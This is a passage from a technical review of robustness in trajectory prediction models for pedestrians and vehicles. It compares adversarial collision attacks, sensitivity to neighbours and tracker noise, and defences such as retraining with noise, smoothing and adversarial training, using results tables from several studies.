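$$d_{j,t} = \lVert \hat{y}^{\,j}_t - \hat{y}^{\,1}_t \rVert$$

between the predicted positions of the neighbour and the altered pedestrian, who is number 1. Any distance below 0.2 m counts as a collision.

The attack also needs to choose which neighbour to aim at, and at which moment. Reducing all the distances together wastes effort on people who are far away, and the closest neighbour is not always the easiest to hit. The researchers therefore give each neighbour and moment a weight $w_{j,t}$, with all weights adding up to 1. The search adjusts the weights $W$ and the displacements $R$ together to minimise

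$$\sum_{j,t} w_{j,t}\,\tanh(d_{j,t}) + 0.1\,\lVert R \rVert - 0.5\,\lVert W \rVert$$

The tanh function levels off at large distances, so distant people have little effect on the result. The second term keeps the displacements small, and the third favours concentrating the weight on one neighbour at one moment. The search uses the model's gradients and stops at the first collision or after 100 rounds.

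| Model | Collision rate before | Collision rate under attack | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| Directional-Pooling | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

The first four models use the same test data. Social-STGCNN and PECNet use different recordings or preprocessing, so their lower rates under attack do not show that they are more robust. All six models date from 2016 to 2021.

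The collision rate has an advantage over ADE in such tests because it compares the forecasts with each other instead of with the recorded future. Two people are unlikely to end up within 0.2 m of each other whatever their past, so the collision rate relies less on the assumption that the altered pedestrian would still have followed the recorded path.

However, the collision rate does not measure how far the forecasts moved. If two predicted paths pass 0.5 m apart, a shift of just over 0.3 m produces a collision. Moving only the last observed position 4 cm sideways would shift a constant-velocity forecast by about 0.5 m after 4.8 seconds. So ordinary extrapolation could explain many of the collisions, unless the model also predicts that people will make way for each other.

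Schumann and colleagues' attack on vehicle predictors had the same aim but very little effect. The two results are not comparable, because the vehicle attack also restricted the future path and had to hit one particular vehicle, while the pedestrian attack could choose any neighbour.

### How much the search and the jitter contribute

Saadatnejad and colleagues also tested random noise averaging 0.2 m per position, which raised Directional-Pooling's collision rate from 7.3% to 17.6%. The crafted displacements were about a fifth as large and raised it to 88.0%. Most of the harm therefore comes from how the displacements are chosen rather than from their size. The comparison somewhat favours the crafted displacements, because the search for them has up to 100 rounds to find a collision. If each scene received only one random draw, keeping the worst of 100 draws would be a fairer test.

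The attack still produced collisions in 37.3% of cases when it could move each position by at most 3 cm. Random noise of 0.2 m more than doubled the original collision rate, so errors of a realistic size could cause some implausible forecasts even without an attacker.

The search has no limit on smoothness, so a crafted path may zigzag in a way that no pedestrian would. The researchers therefore fitted a smooth curve to the altered past before giving it to the model. The collision rate fell from 88.0% to 61.6%, but rose to 72.0% when the search took the smoothing into account. Against that search, smoothing prevented only about a fifth of the added collisions. In the driving-simulator study by Schumann and colleagues, realistic limits removed most of the added error, but that study used stricter limits and a different measure.

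Adding noise to the last observed position changed the pedestrian forecasts more than adding it to any other single position. The adversarial displacements were also largest towards the end of the observed track. Vehicle predictors depend on the latest positions in the same way.

### Whether the models make allowance for other people

To check whether a high collision rate under attack means that a model does not respond to neighbours at all, Saadatnejad and colleagues ran a search that treated the neighbours' forecasts as fixed. In the scene they illustrate, the model moved the neighbour's predicted path out of the way and the attack failed, although the normal attack on the same scene had succeeded. The model therefore responds to neighbours at least sometimes, but one scene does not show how often.

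In a simpler test, two pedestrians walked towards a point where their paths crossed, which they would reach at the same moment. Social-LSTM failed to prevent the collision in the example shown. The social force model, an older model with handwritten rules that make people repel each other, slowed one pedestrian down.

The social force model predicted collisions on only 0.6% to 1.3% of the paths crafted against the neural networks. When the researchers gave paths crafted against one network to another, the second network predicted collisions in 41% to 88% of cases. However, the social force model is less accurate than the networks, and the researchers did not search for paths that would mislead it directly.

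### Whether neighbours improve accuracy

A model's forecasts can change in response to neighbours without becoming more accurate. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to measure how much each input contributes to accuracy. Jost and colleagues later used Shapley values for vehicles. Makansi and colleagues left out a neighbour by cutting its link to the target inside the network, and left out the target's own past by replacing it with that of a person standing still.

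Usually only a few neighbours influence a person, so an average over all of them would hide any effect. The researchers therefore take the most helpful neighbour in each scene and average over scenes:

$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{j}\,\phi_j\bigr]$$

where $\phi_j$ is the contribution of neighbour $j$. They also add a random road user from another scene or another time, who cannot have influenced the target and should contribute nothing.

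On ETH and UCY, nuScenes and the Stanford Drone Dataset (people, cyclists and cars filmed from above on a campus), this score was close to zero, meaning that real neighbours contributed about as little as the random one. The score was higher on recordings of professional basketball, where ten players react constantly to each other and the ball. The table gives the minADE with and without neighbours. The units differ between datasets, so only the percentages are comparable.

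| Dataset | Model | With neighbours | Without neighbours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH and UCY | Social-STGCNN | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% |
| ETH and UCY | Trajectron++ | 0.30 | 0.31 | +3% |
| Stanford Drone | PECNet | 9.29 | 9.28 | 0% |
| nuScenes | Trajectron++ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0% |
| Basketball | PECNet | 7.95 | 9.78 | +23% |
| Basketball | Trajectron++ | 4.86 | 6.62 | +36% |
| Basketball | Trajectron++Edge | 4.78 | 7.49 | +57% |

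Trajectron++Edge is the researchers' version of Trajectron++, which treats each neighbour separately instead of merging neighbours of the same type. Its larger loss on the basketball data suggests that it had learned more from the other players.

The average error could stay the same because gains and losses cancel out, as happened when Roelofs and colleagues deleted parked cars. The social score is less prone to this because it counts only the most helpful neighbour in each scene, but it could still hide a few scenes in which a neighbour matters a lot. A score near zero also does not prove that people ignored each other, since the model may have failed to learn how they interact.

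Deleting neighbours can make a scene unnaturally empty. Makansi and colleagues also tested Trajectron++Edge on the basketball data by replacing each deleted player with a random one from another game. They reached the same conclusions, so the basketball result does not depend on having fewer players on the court.

Zamboni and colleagues obtained a similar result on ETH and UCY by training separate models with and without neighbours. The ADE was 0.436 m without neighbours and 0.438 to 0.440 m with three descriptions of the space that nearby people occupy. A better description might still help. In *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024), the social interaction feature likewise contributed most on basketball data.

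As a rough comparison with vehicles, deleting all neighbours raised minADE by 6% for QEANet and 28% for MTR in the tests by Jost and colleagues. But minADE did not rise for Trajectron++ on nuScenes either, so the small effect on ETH and UCY is not specific to pedestrians. The model and the amount of interaction in the recordings probably matter more than the type of road user.

On the Stanford Drone Dataset, neighbours did not improve PECNet's accuracy in the deletion study, and the attack in the collision study more than quadrupled its collision rate. If a model's forecasts hardly depend on neighbours, the attack only has to steer one forecast into the path of another.

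### Position noise during training

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues cite the noise used by Zamboni and colleagues as an example of a disruptive perturbation, but Zamboni and colleagues added it to the training data to help the network cope with small errors. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m to each coordinate of every position. They also tried rotating each training trajectory by a random angle. The table shows the ADE of their LSTM in metres on the five scenes of ETH and UCY, with no noise in the test data.

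| Training data | ETH | Hotel | Univ | Zara1 | Zara2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.734 | 0.501 | 0.687 | 0.424 | 0.330 | 0.535 |
| With noise | 0.621 | 0.421 | 0.698 | 0.428 | 0.334 | 0.500 |
| With rotations | 0.689 | 0.305 | 0.549 | 0.439 | 0.329 | 0.462 |
| With both | 0.581 | 0.259 | 0.578 | 0.463 | 0.346 | 0.446 |

Noise lowered the average error by 7%, but the whole gain came from ETH and Hotel. Rotations helped most in Hotel, the scene with an unusual walking direction. With noise and rotations together, the error in Hotel was 0.259 m, about the same as Schöller and colleagues measured for a constant-velocity model.

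Noise of 5 cm would shift the endpoint of a constant-velocity forecast computed from the last two positions by about 0.9 m in each coordinate. Training with this noise therefore discourages a network from relying on those two positions alone, which may explain the gain. The test data were clean, so these results do not show how the model performs on noisy input.

### Predictions from real pedestrian trackers

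Da Silva Martins et al. tested three pedestrian predictors on the output of a real tracker, BoT-SORT. They used street video from Oxford and surveillance video from the VIRAT collection, training on the first 80% of each video and testing on the rest. The table gives the minADE in metres over 20 predicted paths on the Oxford video.

| Model | Clean training | Clean training, filtered input | Independent noise in training | Persistent noise in training |
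|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 1.57 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| MART | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| SingularTrajectory | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The filter, a Kalman filter, smooths a track by combining each new measurement with the position expected from earlier ones. It removed 56% of the error for VISTA, 16% for SingularTrajectory and 6% for MART. This error was avoidable, since the filter requires no retraining. The main results do not include the same models on clean input, so the total error the tracker adds remains unknown.

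Training with noise also helped on real tracker output. The tests by Zamboni and colleagues could not show this. Noise that persisted from one step to the next worked better than noise drawn independently at each step, especially for VISTA. For MART, the difference was only 2 cm.

The models also output a region that should contain the true position 95% of the time. After clean training, VISTA's regions contained it only 26% of the time on the Oxford video, compared with 83% for MART. A planner that relied on VISTA's regions would leave far too little space around people, and minADE does not measure this problem.

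### Gaps and swapped identities

In *RealTraj*, Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2024) simulated position noise, missing observations and tracks that have already switched to another person. Da Silva Martins et al. do not deal with the last two. The researchers filled the gaps with straight lines for the models they compared, and swapped the identities of people up to 5 m apart. Two established predictors, Social-Trans and EqMotion, lost considerable accuracy when the input contained detection errors. The researchers' own model lost much less. It receives unlinked detections instead of tracks, so swapped identities cannot affect it.

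Some of these swaps are easier to notice than real ones. If two people 3 m apart exchange identities between observations 0.4 seconds apart, each appears to move at over 7 m/s, which a simple speed check would catch. Real trackers tend to confuse people who are close together. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) describes two people who came so close that the detector drew a single box around both. When they separated, the tracker assigned one person's track to the other.

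Even so, swaps between close neighbours may be a smaller problem than gaps in detection. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) tested pedestrian trackers on JRDB, a set of recordings made by a mobile robot, and found that failures caused by close neighbours were less common than failures during one-second detection gaps. One tracker that had help from the true labels kept the correct identity and position through 87% of these gaps, but a tracker can also do so through fewer than half.

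New tracks are also unreliable. Half a second after a person's track began, the trackers in that study had stably established it in only 39% to 56% of cases, whereas the usual test on ETH and UCY gives a predictor eight clean past positions. The system in *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* makes no forecast for a person with fewer than four past observations, so someone who has just stepped out from behind a parked van would at first have no predicted path.

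## What retraining on perturbed data shows

Retraining helps explain why a model does badly on altered data. The researcher adds perturbed scenes to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the test. If most of the added error disappears, the model mainly lacked examples of such scenes. If the error remains, the alteration may have removed necessary information, or the model may make poor use of what is left.

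Let $E_0$ be the original model's error on unaltered data, $E_1$ its error on altered data, and $E_2$ the retrained model's error on the same altered data. The share of the added error that retraining removes is

$$r = \frac{E_1 - E_2}{E_1 - E_0}$$

If an alteration raises the error from 1 m to 4 m and retraining lowers it to 2 m, then $r$ is 2/3.

### Maps, late detections and headings

For each of their three faults, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues built a training set from the original recordings and one copy with that fault. They trained a new version of each network on this set, then tested it on unaltered data and on data with the same fault. The table gives the minADE in metres and the share removed, which is calculated from the formula above.

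| Fault | Model | Faulty data, before retraining | Faulty data, after retraining | Share of added error removed | Unaltered data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | MotionCNN | 2.93 | 1.59 | 87% | 1.39 → 1.35 (−3%) |
| No map | MultiPath++ | 2.30 | 1.81 | 51% | 1.34 → 1.56 (+16%) |
| Last observation only | LSTM | 9.44 | 9.37 | 2% | 5.16 → 5.17 (0%) |
| Last observation only | MotionCNN | 3.96 | 1.75 | 86% | 1.39 → 1.34 (−4%) |
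| Last observation only | MultiPath++ | 2.49 | 2.40 | 8% | 1.34 → 1.28 (−4%) |
| Heading wrong by 90° | LSTM | 23.45 | 6.30 | 94% | 5.16 → 5.39 (+4%) |
| Heading wrong by 90° | MotionCNN | 18.74 | 1.46 | almost 100% | 1.39 → 1.45 (+4%) |
| Heading wrong by 90° | MultiPath++ | 20.70 | 1.31 | 100% | 1.34 → 1.33 (−1%) |

The wrong heading is the clearest case of a failure caused by missing training examples. Retraining reduced the penalty for MultiPath++ from +1,445% to −1.5%, so the retrained model did slightly better with the wrong heading than with the right one, though the difference is only 2 cm and probably due to chance.

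But the retraining was narrow, because every altered training scene had the same 90-degree offset as the test. A network only had to tell whether a target was moving forwards or sideways in its own frame, and undo a known rotation if it was moving sideways. The result does not show how a network would handle a 40-degree error, or a stationary car whose past positions give no direction. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues leave the effect of the fault's severity to future work.

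The result for late detections is less clear, because retraining helped MotionCNN much more than MultiPath++. The penalty for MotionCNN fell from 185% to 31%, while the penalty for MultiPath++ rose from 86% to 87.5%. (The error of MultiPath++ in metres fell slightly, but its error on unaltered data fell by a larger proportion.) After retraining, MotionCNN had an error of 1.75 m, which is 0.65 m lower than that of MultiPath++. Both models forecast the same scenes, and MultiPath++ also receives the current speed as a number, which MotionCNN does not. At least 0.65 m of the error of MultiPath++ was therefore avoidable and not due to the limited information in a single observation.

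MotionCNN does surprisingly well without the target's speed, perhaps partly because minADE counts only the closest path. Suppose a car's speed could be anything from 0 to 15 m/s, and a model spreads six paths evenly over that range. The speed of the closest path is then off by 0.625 m/s on average, which gives an ADE of only 2.5 m over eight seconds. The map and the neighbours narrow the range further. Before retraining, the past positions always gave the speed, so training did not favour spreading the paths like this. Retraining might help a planner that relies on the single most likely path much less than the minADE suggests.

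It is unclear why MultiPath++ improved so little. The benchmark uses an implementation by Konev, whose work Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues also cite as an example of randomly dropping past observations. If that implementation already dropped observations during ordinary training, the retraining added little new. This would explain the small gain, but not why MultiPath++ ended up behind MotionCNN.

The LSTM also failed to recover, and its error is still 0.54 m higher than the constant-velocity model's. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues conclude that simulating late detections in training helps unless past observations are the only additional information a model can use. This exception covers the LSTM but not MultiPath++, which can also use a map and information about neighbours.

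### The cost of training without maps

After retraining, MotionCNN's error without a map was only 0.20 m higher than its original error with a map. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on the map unnecessarily and learned during retraining to use the rest of the scene better. MultiPath++ recovered less. Its error without a map was 0.22 m higher than MotionCNN's, so some of its error was also avoidable.

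Without a map, the retrained MultiPath++'s error is a reported 16% higher, similar to MotionCNN's 18%. The 16% is relative to the retrained model's own error on unaltered data, which retraining had raised from 1.34 m to 1.56 m. Relative to the original model's 1.34 m, the increase is 35%.

Retraining made MultiPath++ 0.22 m worse with a map and 0.49 m better without one. On average, the retrained model is better only if the map is missing for more than about 31% of forecasts, because 0.31 × 0.49 m is about equal to 0.69 × 0.22 m. Few vehicles would lose their map that often. But a vehicle can easily detect a missing map, so it could keep both versions of the model and switch between them. Switching would be harder with a wrong heading, which the vehicle would first have to detect.

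In the other seven cases, the error on unaltered data changed by less than 5%. Changes this small could come from random differences between training runs.

### Dropping road users during training

If a model is still sensitive to the deletion of non-causal road users after retraining, lost information cannot explain that sensitivity unless some of those road users were wrongly labeled as non-causal.

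Roelofs and colleagues retrained the version of MultiPath++ that forecasts all targets, dropping road users from the training scenes with a probability of 10%. One method could drop any road user for which the Waymo benchmark requires no forecast, and another could drop only the static ones among them. Neither method needs human labels. The researchers then deleted all non-causal road users from the test scenes, as before.

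| Dropped in training | minADE, original scenes | minADE, non-causal deleted | Mean absolute change | Change as a share of the original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.900 m | 0.945 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| Any road user without a required forecast | 0.948 m | 0.988 m | 0.209 m | 22.0% |
| Static road users only | 0.819 m | 0.837 m | 0.183 m | 22.3% |

Dropping static road users during training lowered the error on unaltered scenes by 9% and the absolute change by 19%. The retrained model was more accurate with all non-causal road users deleted than the ordinary model was with all road users present.

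Dropping road users from the training data, whether static or moving, raised the error on unaltered scenes by 5%. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that dropping only static road users works better because they are less likely to be causal. If the car that made the target brake is removed, the target still brakes in the recorded future, and the model learns to predict braking without a visible reason. Relative to the original error, though, both methods reduced the sensitivity equally, so the advantage of dropping only static road users is mostly better accuracy.

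The researchers also used the human labels directly, adding about 30,000 labelled scenes to the training data and deleting only non-causal road users from them. For comparison, they trained another model on the same scenes without the deletions, so the extra data cannot explain the difference. On the remaining labelled scenes, training with the deletions lowered the minADE from 0.395 m to 0.373 m and the absolute change from 0.150 m to 0.138 m. But the change was still 37% of the original error, compared with 38% without the deletions.

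The low drop rate may be one reason for this small effect. The training scenes lost about a tenth of their non-causal road users, while the test scenes lost all of them. Dropping more may not help, however. Roelofs and colleagues tried drop rates of 10%, 50% and 80% for the methods without labels, and 10% worked best.

### Augmentation and smoothing against crafted trajectories

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their crafted trajectories often change acceleration, which is rare in normal driving. They tried two defences on the ApolloScape data. Data augmentation adds random changes to half of the training trajectories, within the same physical limits as the attack. Smoothing replaces each position with the average of itself and the positions before and after it. If an attack moves one position by 0.9 m, smoothing shifts three positions by 0.3 m each instead. In these tests, the attacker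 took the defence into account.

| Defence | Error under attack | Error on normal trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing, with retraining | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing all trajectories, no retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only suspicious trajectories, no retraining | −12% | +6% |

The attack had raised the ADE on this dataset to 3.4 times its normal value. A reduction of 26% would still leave it about 2.5 times as high, although this is a rough estimate because the 26% is an average over six measures of error. (The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 28%.)

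Smoothing trajectories as a defence without retraining the models raised their error on normal data by 28%, because they had not been trained on smoothed trajectories.

Augmentation reduced the error of Trajectron++ by 24%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. Smoothing instead helped FQA, which relies mainly on the last two positions. This suggests that Trajectron++ had lacked varied training examples, while FQA was vulnerable because of how it uses its input.

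Zhang and colleagues used a detector that flags a trajectory as suspicious if its acceleration varies more than a set threshold. It caught 88% of the crafted trajectories but also flagged 27% of the normal ones. If 10 out of 10,000 trajectories were crafted, it would catch about 9 of them and raise about 2,700 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the only response is to smooth the trajectory, but a vehicle could not brake at every alarm.

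In the simulated hard-braking case, retraining with the defences reduced the sideways deviation from 1.27 m to 0.91 m and the required deceleration from 12 to 6 m/s². Retraining did not help when an attack hid a real lane change, because the attack's path was already smooth.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the attack itself to generate training examples. At each step, a search finds a harmful change $\delta$ for the model as it currently is, and the model then learns to predict the recorded future $Y$ despite that change:

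$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta}\; L_\theta(X + \delta,\, Y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for its training error. Zhang and colleagues decided against this method because it takes a lot of computation and may not protect against attacks with other goals. Cao, Xu and colleagues adapted it to trajectory prediction as RobustTraj in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

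Many predictors sample their forecasts randomly, which makes gradients a poor guide when searching for adversarial changes. RobustTraj avoids this by using the model's most likely latent value in the search instead of a random one. It also trains on unaltered trajectories and additional simulated ones, and penalises large changes in the model's internal representation of past motion under attack.

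The researchers tested AgentFormer on nuScenes against changes of up to 1 m in each coordinate. The average displacement error (ADE) is for the best of five predicted paths.

| Training or defence | Unaltered data | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.86 m | 8.57 m |
| Augmentation and smoothing from Zhang and colleagues | 2.13 m | 6.62 m |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.56 m | 6.81 m |
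| RobustTraj | 1.95 m | 2.86 m |

At this limit, RobustTraj reduced the error under attack by two thirds and raised the normal error by 5%. The paper's headline figures, a 46% reduction and a 3% increase, are for changes of up to 0.5 m. In a simulation with a planner, the ordinary model led to 10 collisions under attack and the RobustTraj version led to none.

Most of the protection comes from the improved search, and the other additions mainly restore normal accuracy. In a smaller version of AgentFormer attacked with changes of up to 0.5 m, the improved search alone lowered the error under attack from 6.86 m to 3.88 m but raised the normal error from 2.05 m to 2.61 m. With the complete method, the error under attack was 3.69 m and the normal error was 2.14 m.

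These attacks limit how far each position moves but not the acceleration this requires. AdvDO, which respects physical limits, raised AgentFormer's ADE on the same dataset to only 3.39 m. Much of the 8.57 m error, and of the improvement from retraining, may therefore come from paths that no car could drive.

Training with the recorded future as the correct answer may also make the model's forecasts respond too late to real manoeuvres. The model learns to ignore displacements of up to a metre, but a driver who speeds up or swerves produces similar displacements. If such manoeuvres are rare, the average error on unaltered data would hardly show the problem.

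### The basis of AdvDO's 54%

In the AdvDO study, Cao and colleagues report that adversarial training with their own attack increased robustness by 54%, but they do not explain how they calculated this. The figure matches the share of the added ADE that the training removed. AdvDO had raised AgentFormer's ADE from 1.83 m to 3.39 m, and after training it was 2.54 m:

$$\frac{3.39 - 2.54}{3.39 - 1.83} = \frac{0.85}{1.56} \approx 54\%$$

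The ADE under attack itself fell by only 25%. By the same formula, training removed just 28% of the added FDE.

Retraining also made forecasts on unaltered data worse. The miss rate, the share of targets for which every predicted path is too far from the true one, fell from 44.0% to 36.4% under attack but rose from 28.2% to 35.1% on unaltered data. The retrained model does almost as well under attack as without one, largely because its normal forecasts got worse. Since attacks are presumably very rare, it would miss more targets in ordinary use than the original model.

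The method behind AdvDO was more useful when the changes it made were not adversarial. Cao and colleagues used it to generate realistic variations of recorded trajectories, shifted forwards, backwards or sideways. Adding these to the training data lowered AgentFormer's ADE on unaltered data from 1.83 m to 1.69 m.

### Training with random noise

Randomized smoothing, the defence that Schumann and colleagues tested in 2026, makes a forecast from each of $N$ noisy copies of the past trajectory $x$ and averages the results:

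$$g(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x + \varepsilon_i)$$

Here $f$ is the original predictor and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. They used 20 copies and added the noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering that produce them. The predictor can be used unchanged or trained with the same noise. The table gives the ADE on rounD's roundabout recordings for control noise equivalent to about 0.25 m in position.

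| Model | Noise used | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | None | 0.12 m | 4.99 m | 6.34 m |
| Trajectron++ | Only when forecasting | 0.53 m | 2.82 m | 4.88 m |
| Trajectron++ | In training and forecasting | 0.38 m | 0.49 m | 1.10 m |
| ADAPT | None | 0.54 m | 0.66 m | 0.75 m |
| ADAPT | Only when forecasting | 0.49 m | 0.54 m | 0.57 m |
| ADAPT | In training and forecasting | 0.65 m | 0.67 m | 0.69 m |

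Retraining Trajectron++ with random noise, but no attacks, reduced its error under the smaller attack by 90%. The model had evidently lacked examples of slightly different past trajectories. This also supports the suspicion that its sudden jump in error on rounD had little to do with the search for the worst case. Retraining ADAPT with this noise made its forecasts worse than using the noise only when forecasting.

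Schumann and colleagues conclude that the defence reduces accuracy on normal data only slightly, if at all, except for Trajectron++ on rounD. There, even the setting that reduced accuracy least raised the model's error on normal data from 0.116 m to 0.300 m. On the left turns from L-GAP, the same model lost no accuracy with a small amount of position noise, but its error under attack fell by only 1% to 4%.

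### Whether robustness carries over

In the AdvDO study, Cao and colleagues ran a small test of transfer between two attacks. They trained AgentFormer against either AdvDO or the search by Zhang and colleagues, then tested each version against both. The values are ADE under attack.

| AgentFormer trained on | Attacked by the search | Attacked by AdvDO |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 2.34 m | 3.39 m |
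| Recorded data and search attacks | 2.72 m | 2.81 m |
| Recorded data and AdvDO attacks | 2.42 m | 2.54 m |

Training against AdvDO did not protect the model from the search attack. Training against the search attack made the model worse under that attack but better under AdvDO. Cao and colleagues suspect that the unrealistic paths from the search are poor training examples. The mixed results also suggest that both retrained models became less responsive to recent motion in general, which helps against a strong attack but reduces accuracy under a weak one.

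In two of the studies, training on random changes also made models more robust to adversarial ones, at least for Trajectron++. Training on synthetic faults protects less reliably against real ones. In the nuScenes tests with real trackers, adding random position shifts to the training data improved predictions with two trackers and worsened them with a third.

None of these studies tests whether retraining on one kind of change (deleted road users, degraded data or crafted trajectories) also protects a model against the other two. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues tested each retrained model only on the fault it was retrained on, and Roelofs and colleagues tested theirs only on deletions. Newer work on defences concentrates on attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists augmentation, several forms of adversarial training and a method based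 on causal inference, and notes that much of the research still assumes an attacker with full access to the model. Perhaps no study has yet compared all three kinds of test on the same model.

Retraining a model on one kind of perturbation may make it more vulnerable to another. A model that has learned to correct a wrong heading has to rely more on past positions, which are what an attacker alters. Training without maps also makes a model depend more on past motion, and in the DTP-Attack tests the version with a map was the hardest to fool. Researchers could check for such conflicts by training one version of a model on each kind of perturbation and testing every version on all of them, as well as on unaltered data.

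Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues warn that a retrained model can still behave erratically on faults that were not in its training data. To guarantee robustness through retraining, developers would have to identify every possible complication in advance, which the researchers consider probably unfeasible. The researchers have also not yet tested whether retraining on simulated faults improves forecasts in a real vehicle.
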